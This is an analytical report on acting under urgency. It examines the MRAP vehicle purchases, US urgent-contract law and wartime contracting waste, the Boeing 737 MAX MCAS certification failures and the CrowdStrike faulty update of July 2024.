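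Under normal rules, most of those vehicles would have waited for the operational tests. The Pentagon could justify sending them earlier because it had first tested crew protection, where a flaw could kill people, and mechanics could repair vehicles that kept breaking down. Having several suppliers also helped, since the Marine Corps could drop a bad design without stopping the programme.

Sullivan thought other buyers could also use proven technology, keep requirements few, make suppliers compete and leave the government in charge of fitting radios and other equipment. But two of the programme's advantages were not practical to copy. Congress provided about $22.7 billion, mostly outside the normal budget, and the Pentagon gave the MRAP priority over nearly everything else it was buying, which would mean little if many programmes had the same priority.

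### What testing found too late

The Pentagon's independent test office reported in DoD's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* that all six main versions protected their crews against the threats in the requirements. But it judged two of them, the RG-33L and the RG-31, unsuitable for operations. Both were unreliable, and the RG-33L was also difficult to tow. The manufacturers of these two versions had orders for about 2,800 vehicles, a fifth of the total, though some of these may have been other versions. The Army's own evaluators rated every version suitable "with limitations".

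The MRAPs' size and weight also made them hard to use off-road and in narrow city streets. The test office accepted that the rush was necessary, but pointed out that minimal early testing left little chance to correct designs before troops used the vehicles. GAO found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every company's vehicles, and warned that design changes might mean refitting thousands already delivered. Two companies supplied 110 vehicles, less than 1% of the 14,173 on order, that passed the contract's acceptance checks but then performed too poorly in the first phase of tests to be sent to war.

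The minimal requirements did not cover explosively formed penetrators, bombs that fire a slug of metal through heavy armour, so the Pentagon had to develop extra armour while the vehicles were in use. Buying five companies' designs sped up production but left the services with five sets of parts and repair procedures.

Officials checked prices less carefully than crew protection. Military Periscope's *Audit Discovers Flaws In Marine MRAP Purchase* (2009) reports the inspector general's finding that they failed to obtain fair prices in the 2007 purchase. An earlier audit, summarised in beSpacific's *DOD OIG Reports*, had criticised the Marine Corps for buying a related bomb-disposal vehicle from Force Protection without competition, although it knew of other suppliers. The nine MRAP contracts are good evidence that competition was possible even in a hurry.

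### Did the vehicles save enough lives for their cost?

Pentagon officials once estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives. That is very hard to believe, because about 6,800 American service members died in both wars from all causes. The estimate could be right only if nearly everyone who survived an attack in an MRAP would have died in another vehicle.

The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that MRAPs did not noticeably reduce deaths compared with medium-armoured vehicles costing about a third as much. Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder replied in the same magazine that the MRAP was worth the money. The disagreement is hard to settle by comparing units' losses, because commanders may have sent the best-protected vehicles to the most dangerous roads. An MRAP unit could then lose as many people as a Humvee unit even if its vehicles were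 much safer. Comparing individual explosions is also imperfect, because insurgents used larger bombs against heavier vehicles.

By a rough calculation, if saving a life is worth $10 million, the programme had to save about 2,300 lives to justify spending $22.7 billion, ignoring injuries prevented and the cost of running the vehicles. That is a third of all American deaths in the two wars. Saving that many is not impossible, but it would be hard to achieve if the alternative was an armoured Humvee rather than an unarmoured one.

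The delay before 2007 made the bar harder to reach. About 900 American service members died in Iraq in 2007 and about 300 in 2008. By the end of 2007, companies had built only 3,305 of the 16,204 MRAPs they would produce by July 2009, so about four-fifths came after the deadliest year in Iraq. Many could still protect troops there and in Afghanistan, where the fighting later grew worse, but they would probably have saved more lives if the Marines had started buying them in 2005. There was therefore a strong case for hurrying, even if there was less reason to buy 16,000 vehicles.

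### The American exception for urgent contracts

US law normally requires agencies to let all qualified suppliers compete. It makes an exception for "unusual and compelling urgency". As the regulation quoted by SamSearch puts it, the government must face being "seriously injured" unless it can limit the number of suppliers it asks for offers. The law attaches several conditions:

- The agency must still ask as many suppliers as is practicable.
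- An official must justify the decision in writing. The justification may follow the award if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay.
- The contract may last only as long as the agency needs to meet the emergency and hold a competition, and no more than a year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.
- The agency must normally publish its justification within 30 days of the award.
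- Lack of advance planning is no excuse, much as in the British rule against urgency that the buyer caused.

In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases. Crowell's *FAR Part 6 Crosswalk* shows that the rewrite kept the urgency exception under a new number, and the Pentagon has used the new version since 1 February 2026. Statutes set the main limits on the exception, so rewriting the regulation could not remove them.

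The accompanying guidance in DoD's *Class Deviation* gives examples of when the exception may be appropriate. Most are easy to check, such as damage from a fire or flood, or a repair an aircraft needs to carry out its mission. But the list also includes purchase requests with certain priority codes in the military supply system. These codes partly reflect the requesting unit's own view of how badly it needs something, so a reviewer who accepts one without further evidence is relying on the claimant.

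In June 2026, the White House budget office announced the first proposals to make the rewrite permanent (OMB, 2026). Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that the proposed text sets out the limits and required justification separately for each exception, which should make them easier to follow. The proposed text would also let a Pentagon contracting officer approve awards of up to $10 million without competition, compared with $900,000 at most other agencies. The officer would still have to justify the award, but many contracts would not need approval from anyone more senior.

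Under the proposals, purchasing rules that no statute requires would also expire unless officials renewed them. Wiley gives the period as five years, and Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* gives it as four. Sunset clauses usually end emergency powers, but this one could end some checks on purchasing. It would not affect the one-year limit or the ban on using poor planning as an excuse, because Congress wrote both into law.

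### Where the $31 billion to $60 billion estimate came from

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to examine waste and fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that the government had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion of the $206 billion in contracts and grants from 2002 to 2011. The total includes projected spending for the last months of that period.

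The commission put waste at 10% to 20% of the total and fraud at 5% to 9%. Together they make up 15% to 29%, or $31 billion to $60 billion. There was no accepted way to measure waste, so these percentages are an informed judgement, which the commission made after 25 hearings, 15 trips to the region and a review of hundreds of audits. The estimate could be too high because auditors tend to look where they suspect trouble. But it leaves out projects that would become useless later because the Iraqi or Afghan government could not afford to run them, and the commission warned that those losses could be larger than the rest.

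The commission did not divide its total among weak competition, poor oversight and other causes, but it estimated the cost of weak competition on the Army's largest support contract. Kellogg Brown and Root (KBR) won that contract, LOGCAP III, in a competition in December 2001. It covered services such as meals, housing and maintenance, and grew to more than $36 billion over ten years. KBR was the only supplier under the contract, so it never had to compete for an individual order.

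When the Army later made companies compete for similar work in Afghanistan, operating costs fell by 9%. Applying that saving to all of LOGCAP III gives about $3.3 billion, or 5% to 11% of the commission's total. This estimate may be too high, since the Army could hardly have held a competition for every order in the first months of the Iraq war. It may also be too low, because the later competition gave each winner a region of Afghanistan for up to five years, and more competition might have saved more.

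The time limit in the urgent-contract exception could not have prevented this, because it applies to contracts awarded without competition, and the Army had awarded LOGCAP III competitively before the Iraq war began. Officials could meet a new need quickly by adding an order to the existing contract. For its programme to train Iraqi police, the State Department gave the company DynCorp a temporary $1.4 billion order for four months, without explaining why other companies had no chance to bid, and then extended it until May 2008.

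Poor oversight wasted money even where the price was reasonable. At one base in Iraq, the Army paid KBR for vehicle mechanics who were busy only 10% to 15% of the time. KBR had told junior officials that the mechanics were underused, but they did nothing. Across the government, the number of contract specialists grew by only 3% between 1992 and 2009, although contracting had increased enormously.

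Some projects would have been wasteful under any contractor. In 2009, the US Agency for International Development started a $60 million scheme to give Afghan farmers vouchers for seed and fertiliser. Under pressure to spend $1 million a day, it expanded the scheme to $360 million within weeks. Some of the goods ended up on sale in Pakistan, and the scheme paid villagers for work they had previously done for nothing. Farmers facing a drought did need seed quickly, but the government itself chose the daily spending target.

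### The contract to import fuel into Iraq

In March 2003 the US Army Corps of Engineers hired KBR, without competition, to restore Iraq's oil industry. The work grew to include importing fuel, and the orders reached $2.5 billion. Bunnatine Greenhouse, the Corps's senior contracting official, signed the award but added a handwritten warning against letting the contract run for more than a year. The Corps awarded competitive replacement contracts in January 2004.

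The Corps considered the work so urgent that it told KBR to start before they had agreed the terms, specifications or price. Purchasing rules allow this but require a final agreement within 180 days or before the company has done 40% of the work, because a company that can recover its costs has little reason to keep them down. On all ten orders, KBR had finished the work and incurred almost all the costs before the two sides agreed. Changing requirements, funding problems and inadequate proposals from KBR contributed to the delay.

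The Pentagon's auditors then questioned $221 million of fuel costs. The government paid nearly all of it, because KBR had already spent the money. But it excluded half of the disputed amount when calculating KBR's fee, which saved about $5.5 million if the fee was 5%.

Iraq needed fuel at once, so the Corps had good reason to let KBR start. But that does not explain why it let KBR complete ten orders without an agreed price. It could have authorised a few weeks of deliveries at a time and required agreement on the price of each order before issuing the next, much as the Marine Corps tied vehicle orders to test results.

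The Army had similar trouble with LOGCAP III. Auditors recommended withholding 15% of payments on orders that still lacked final terms, and the contracting officer agreed. More senior officials overruled them.

### The Truman Committee and wartime renegotiation

The senators who proposed the Commission on Wartime Contracting modelled it on the committee Senator Harry Truman led during the Second World War. The Senate set up the Truman Committee in March 1941, nine months before the United States entered the war, so it could examine contracts while officials could still change them. The commission began work five years into the Iraq war and published its final report a few months before American troops left Iraq.

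Truman's committee first investigated the Army's new training camps, whose builders were paid their costs plus a fee. Its criticism of waste there helped persuade Congress to move the work to the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1943 it revealed that a Wright Aeronautical factory in Ohio was delivering defective aircraft engines that inspectors had passed. An Army court later convicted three officers of neglect of duty. But when the War Department asked Truman to stop inquiring into a large secret project, which turned out to be the atomic bomb, he agreed.

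People often credit the committee with saving $10 billion to $15 billion. Most of that would be waste it prevented rather than money it recovered, so nobody can verify the figure. The changes to camp construction and engine inspection are better evidence of its value.

Congress dealt with excessive profits separately, by giving officials the power in 1942 to renegotiate war contracts after companies had started or finished the work. Companies were making unfamiliar goods in huge quantities, so neither side could predict the cost well. If a company agreed to make a part for $100, expecting it to cost $90, and mass production cut the cost to $60, officials could decide that a profit of $15 was enough and take back the other $25. They generally looked at a company's war business for the whole year, so losses on one contract could offset gains on another.

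Renegotiation let the government order first and correct the price later. It recovered about $11 billion, but the net gain was well under half of that, since wartime taxes would have taken most of the profits anyway. Critics objected that companies had less reason to cut costs if officials could take the savings. To address this, the law told officials to allow efficient companies higher profits, though it left much to their discretion. The Supreme Court upheld renegotiation in 1948. Congress renewed it for the Korean War and let it lapse in the 1970s.

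The Commission on Wartime Contracting had no power to recover money. It made 15 recommendations in its final report, including a permanent inspector general for overseas operations. In 2013 Congress adopted a weaker version of that office, in which an existing inspector general leads oversight of each new operation. Reviving renegotiation, which can take back excessive profit, would have helped with only part of the losses the commission found. KBR had already spent the disputed fuel money, and idle mechanics still had to be paid.

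## The Boeing 737 MAX and its flight-control software

The 737 MAX is an updated version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, developed under pressure from a competitor with a more fuel-efficient aircraft. In 2018 and 2019, two of the new planes crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor caused software that few pilots had heard of to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had gone through certification, but its software was examined too narrowly, and the Boeing employees who did much of the checking did not pass on what they knew. After the first crash, a draft review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Boeing had broken no rules. The crash also forced a decision on whether the aircraft could keep flying while Boeing wrote a fix.

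### Airbus's new engines and Boeing's promise on training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was considering a new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner business told staff that the company would probably not put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing announced the re-engined 737 in August. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

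Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million. In 2014, two years before the FAA decided the question, Boeing told the public that pilots would not need a simulator course.

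A delay would have left airlines without the fuel savings for longer, but they had other aircraft to fly and nobody's safety depended on getting the MAX quickly. The schedule was not obviously too short, since Boeing applied for certification in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. Managers did keep a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work on testing the aircraft's electronics to save money. But the training promise probably did more harm than the schedule, because it gave Boeing a reason to make new systems look familiar.

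Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements of blame therefore deserve some caution. Its most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes, although the staff chose which to quote.

### How a manufacturer's employees certify its aircraft

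The FAA approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms it is safe to operate. A company that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate and may win exceptions from newer rules. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a design from 1967. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings, after Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive.

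Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays these authorized representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. Delegation lets the agency use people who know the aircraft well and concentrate its own staff on the riskiest parts. It works only if the representatives can resist pressure from their employer and tell the FAA when something is wrong.

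In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee documented four cases in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not all of them broke FAA rules. It also cites the Transportation Department's inspector general, who reported that the FAA opened a formal case against Boeing in November 2018 over pressure on such representatives.

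A dispute over another Boeing aircraft, the 787, shows how a manufacturer can create urgency for its regulator. Boeing removed a layer of copper foil that helped protect the fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. FAA specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the committee that by then Boeing could cite its delivery schedule and the cost of scrapping finished wings as reasons to approve the change.

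Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, answered that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they do not deliver it without approval. Vaccine makers took the same kind of risk in 2020 when they produced doses before trials finished. The arrangement is sound if the regulator is willing to let the manufacturer lose its money.

### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them in a different position. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise. A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, meaning that it loses lift, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. It worked as follows:

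1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps up, the flight computer tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, for up to about ten seconds. This pushed the nose down.
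3. The pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
4. Two cutout switches stopped it completely by disconnecting the stabilizer's electric motor. The pilots then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore set off MCAS again and again on an aircraft that was flying normally.

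Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, two programme leaders approved a change to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall. The change made MCAS work at low speed too, where it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. But Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system or its sensor failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two leaders, later told the committee that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

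### What Boeing knew and what it told the FAA

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it, but the company could find no record of telling the FAA, which the rules did not require it to do. One pilot's slow reaction doesn't show how often others would fail, but it was a good reason to test more pilots.

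The clearest link between cost and an omission is in Boeing meeting minutes from June 2013, which record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabilizer, and an authorized representative agreed. FAA staff did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

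The reliance on one sensor is harder to attribute to cost. A representative asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, and in 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised the danger of false readings, which colleagues discounted. Boeing later told the FAA that it had identified false readings as a possible failure but left them out of its analysis on the basis of "Engineering judgment". That may simply have been a mistake about risk. Boeing's treatment of a related proposal fits the cost explanation better. When an engineer suggested in 2013 that the MAX should calculate its airspeed from other data, as a check on its sensors, managers refused because of the expense and the risk that pilots would need simulator training.

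On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS, its chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed had not heard about the redesign and believed that MCAS operated far outside normal flight. That August the agency provisionally decided that pilots could learn the differences between the aircraft through computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

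Forkner's messages show the financial motive for limiting training. In 2017 he wrote about persuading airlines not to use simulators, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." It is less certain that anyone deliberately hid the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions of 30 March. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year.

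Boeing kept a second fault from pilots. The MAX was supposed to warn them when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, along with new software for a later model. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash. Boeing did not consider the warning critical to safety. A working warning would not have stopped MCAS, but it could have pointed the pilots to the faulty sensor.

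Boeing argues that pilots already knew how to respond to a faulty activation of MCAS. To them it would resemble a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without a command, and the response is to use the cutout switches whatever the cause. On that reasoning, the manual did not need to mention MCAS, and repeated activations were no worse than one. Boeing reviewed its certification work in December 2018 and told the FAA it had found no violation.

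### The Lion Air crash

Events on 28 October 2018 give that defence some support. A mechanic at the Indonesian airline Lion Air had just fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX, and on the next flight its false reading activated MCAS. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings to maintenance staff but did not mention the switches or the stabilizer.

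The next crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots were also dealing with several other warnings, and after 13 minutes the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The airline shares responsibility, since Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly documenting the sensor repair showed a different aircraft. But the earlier flight is weak evidence that two pilots would normally cope, because a third pilot was also in the cockpit.

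### Why the MAX kept flying

Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots on 6 and 7 November. The instructions described how to deal with a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. The FAA had named the system in a draft, then deleted the reference. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it. Later that month a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

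In early December, FAA staff estimated the danger with the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The method projects the number of fatal accidents from a fleet's expected flying time, a fault's likely frequency and the chance that the fault will lead to a crash. The staff assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly over 30 years and that one pilot in 100 would fail to handle a false activation. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 in the plane. They projected that, without a fix, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even if pilots had the new instructions.

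On its own figures, the FAA had an arguable case for letting the MAX fly for a few more months, even though fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground it. The FAA expected Boeing to finish the fix by July 2019. Fifteen crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 is one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months would add up to 267 such years, or roughly a 3% chance of another crash before the fix. Grounding them would also have been expensive. Southwest later reportedly lost $67,000 a day for each grounded MAX.

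That case depended almost entirely on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the expected number of crashes before July would rise from 0.03 to 0.28, and if half failed, it would be 1.4. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed help. The new instructions should have improved the odds, so half is probably too pessimistic, but it is hard to see what supported a failure rate as low as one in 100. The slow response of Boeing's test pilot was further evidence against that rate, but the company apparently had not shared this evidence.

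The FAA could also have reduced the danger without grounding the fleet by explaining MCAS in its instructions, requiring a simulator session before pilots flew the MAX again, or stopping new deliveries until the fix was ready. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the total to 387. On 30 January 2019, Boeing was still proposing to teach pilots about MCAS through written material alone. The FAA accepted the proposal for evaluation on 1 March but warned that written material might not be enough.

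The House committee could not find out which senior officials had seen the risk analysis. Bahrami told its staff that he was not familiar with the details, and defended the decision to keep the plane flying by saying that the cockpit's design relies on pilots to intervene. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator later in 2019, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. In later written answers, he acknowledged that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS and had already decided to require a redesign.

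On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand, and they apparently switched the electric power back on. American investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's errors, such as leaving the engines at take-off power. Even so, the FAA's plan had depended on crews carrying out this procedure under stress.

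China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. It stayed grounded for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. In the corrected version, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest over training.

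Boeing's influence on the checks continued after the grounding. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The agency ran those tests while deciding whether the aircraft could return to service, and the assumption they examined, about pilots' reaction time, had failed in both crashes.

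### The 2020 law and the deadline Congress relaxed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to Air Freight News, the act required manufacturers to set up internal safety systems and ordered an outside review of the Boeing unit that certifies the company's own designs. It also barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner after 27 December 2022 that lacked a modern crew-alerting system, which Boeing had avoided installing on the MAX.

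Boeing had expected the two remaining models, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, to be certified before then. When it became clear that they would miss the date, Boeing asked Congress for relief. The company argued that different warning systems within one family of aircraft could confuse pilots who moved between them, and its chief executive said it might cancel the MAX 10. Boeing really was short of time, but its own slow progress was the cause. The argument about confusion had some merit, though Boeing could have avoided the problem by installing a modern system on every MAX.

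Congress relaxed the rule in a spending law at the end of December 2022. The ban now covers only designs for which a company applied on or after 27 December 2020, so it does not affect the MAX 7 or MAX 10. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out what Congress required in return. Every MAX must have two improvements or their equivalents:

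- A "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which adds a calculated value as a check on the physical sensors.
- A way for pilots to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings, which can distract them in an emergency.

Starting one year after the MAX 10 is certified, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a new MAX without these improvements. Starting three years after certification, nobody may operate an older MAX without them. The law requires Boeing to pay for the improvements and the FAA to brief Congress every quarter, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the provisions, *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*.

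This was better than simply extending the deadline, because the original rule would have left the hundreds of MAX aircraft already in service unchanged, whereas the new one requires airlines to modify them. But Congress tied the dates to the certification of the MAX 10 instead of setting a fixed final date, so each delay by Boeing also postponed the improvements to the rest of the fleet. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, and *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that airlines now have until October 2029 to modify existing aircraft. That is almost seven years after Congress granted the relief and 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

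### The exemption Boeing withdrew

In late 2023 Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption for the MAX 7. The engine anti-ice system could overheat the surrounding structure if pilots left it on for more than five minutes in dry air, and pieces might break off. Boeing wanted until May 2026 to design a fix, and in the meantime pilots would have to remember to switch the system off. MAX models already in service had the same fault and relied on the same instruction, which was an argument for treating the MAX 7 the same way. But the exemption would have put more aircraft with a known defect into service and again relied on pilots to compensate.

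On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had failed to refit the bolts that held it in place. The accident had nothing to do with engine ice, but it made Boeing's request for leniency much harder to defend, and the company withdrew its application later that month under pressure from senators. The FAA also limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month, and did not raise that limit until October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025).

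The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 with a redesigned anti-ice system. Airlines waited longer for the aircraft than they would have with an exemption, but it came without the defect. Boeing's *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026) describes a multi-year effort that included safety assessments and reviews of how pilots interact with the aircraft.

### Delegation in 2026

The FAA did more of the work itself on these last two models. It says it performed or directly reviewed significant parts of the MAX 7's certification, including the flight controls and the system safety assessments. The MAX 10, for which Boeing has 1,555 orders, is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Ryan reports that Boeing flew nearly 1,000 test flights with it. Shortly before approval, the FAA examined a software problem affecting some aborted landings and concluded that it was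 not a safety concern.

Boeing has regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, inspectors had found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 the FAA returned the task to Boeing in full (FAA, 2026).

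Alternating weeks was a sensible way to restore delegation, because it let the FAA compare results before giving up its own checks. But Boeing's staff knew that the agency was watching and that the company's authority depended on the result, and they may be less strict once deliveries fall behind schedule. The comparison also tested whether Boeing builds aircraft to an approved design, whereas the danger in MCAS came from the design itself. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider certification authority for three years from June 2025, so it must decide on renewal again in 2028, before airlines have to finish modifying the older MAX aircraft.

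## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent files describing new threats to all its customers at once, with fewer checks than it applied to new versions of its software. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them at airlines, banks and hospitals. Nobody had to argue that this file was urgent, because every file of its kind was released this way. Its stated purpose was to gather data on possible attack methods, and loading it on a single test computer would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

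### The slow route and the fast route

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block other programs. This part loads early during startup, before most malicious software can run. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

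CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a slow release process for new versions of the sensor. Engineers ran automated and manual tests, including stress tests. The company then installed the new version on its own computers, offered it to early adopters and finally released it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Each sensor version for Windows also went through Microsoft's certification programme for drivers, which run in the kernel.

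The fast route was for "Rapid Response Content", files that tell the sensor what behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike stress-tested each new category of content once, but not each file. A program called the Content Validator checked each file for errors before release. The file then went to all customers at once, and they could not postpone it, even if they had chosen to run an older sensor.

Microsoft's certification did not close this gap, because its tests used the content files current at the time. A later file could change how a certified driver behaved without any new test. Customers were relying on the supplier's own checks, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees.

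CrowdStrike points out that a content file holds configuration data and "is not code or a kernel driver". That is a fair reason for lighter testing, since changing a setting is usually less risky than rewriting a program. But code in the kernel reads the file and acts on it, so bad data can crash a computer just as bad code can.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks abusing named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to each other. To detect these attacks, analysts fill in the fields of a template to describe suspicious behaviour, and the sensor compares each field with a value taken from activity on the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values.

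The mismatch did no harm at first because analysts had put a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look up the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there, and the stress test on 5 March used content designed to match any value. CrowdStrike released the first content for the template that day and three more entries in April, all of which worked.

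On 19 July the company released two new entries, one of which required a specific match in field 21. The Content Validator approved it because the validator was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and picked up whatever was stored next in memory. It treated this as the address of a piece of text and tried to read from there, but the address was invalid, so Windows shut the computer down. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the error, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

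CrowdStrike had tested both the sensor and the template, so the airline Delta (2024) overstates the case when it alleges in a lawsuit that the company did not subject its changes to "even the most basic tests". But CrowdStrike never ran the July file on a real computer before release. According to its review, the company trusted the earlier tests, the validator and the successful releases in the spring, none of which had involved a specific match in field 21.

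### 78 minutes, and days of repairs

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Only Windows computers that were online in those 78 minutes and running a recent version of its sensor software could receive it.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors to be back online. A fault that looks easy for the supplier to reverse can therefore do lasting harm to customers.

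Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because big organisations use CrowdStrike on computers that many people depend on. Parametrix, which insures businesses against technology outages, estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. That figure comes from a model and leaves out smaller companies and other countries.

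Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Its chief executive put the cost at $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike said the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Both figures could be right, because a customer can lose far more than its contract allows it to recover.

### How urgent was the file?

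The general argument for the fast route is sound. If criminals start using a new technique today, a customer who can't detect it until next month is at extra risk for a month. In the summary of its review, CrowdStrike (2024) argues that regular content updates let security products "quickly adapt to emerging threats".

The July file is a poor example of that need. CrowdStrike's review describes it as part of regular operations, intended to gather data from customers' computers on "possible novel threat techniques". CrowdStrike's earlier post, *Technical Details*, makes it sound more pressing. It says the file targeted newly observed malicious pipes in common tools for controlling hacked computers, so real attackers were probably using the technique somewhere. But neither account mentions a particular attack under way that the file would have stopped. The company had also released no new entries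 for this template in the previous 12 weeks. Attackers might have changed their methods in July, but neither account explains why customers could not wait another hour.

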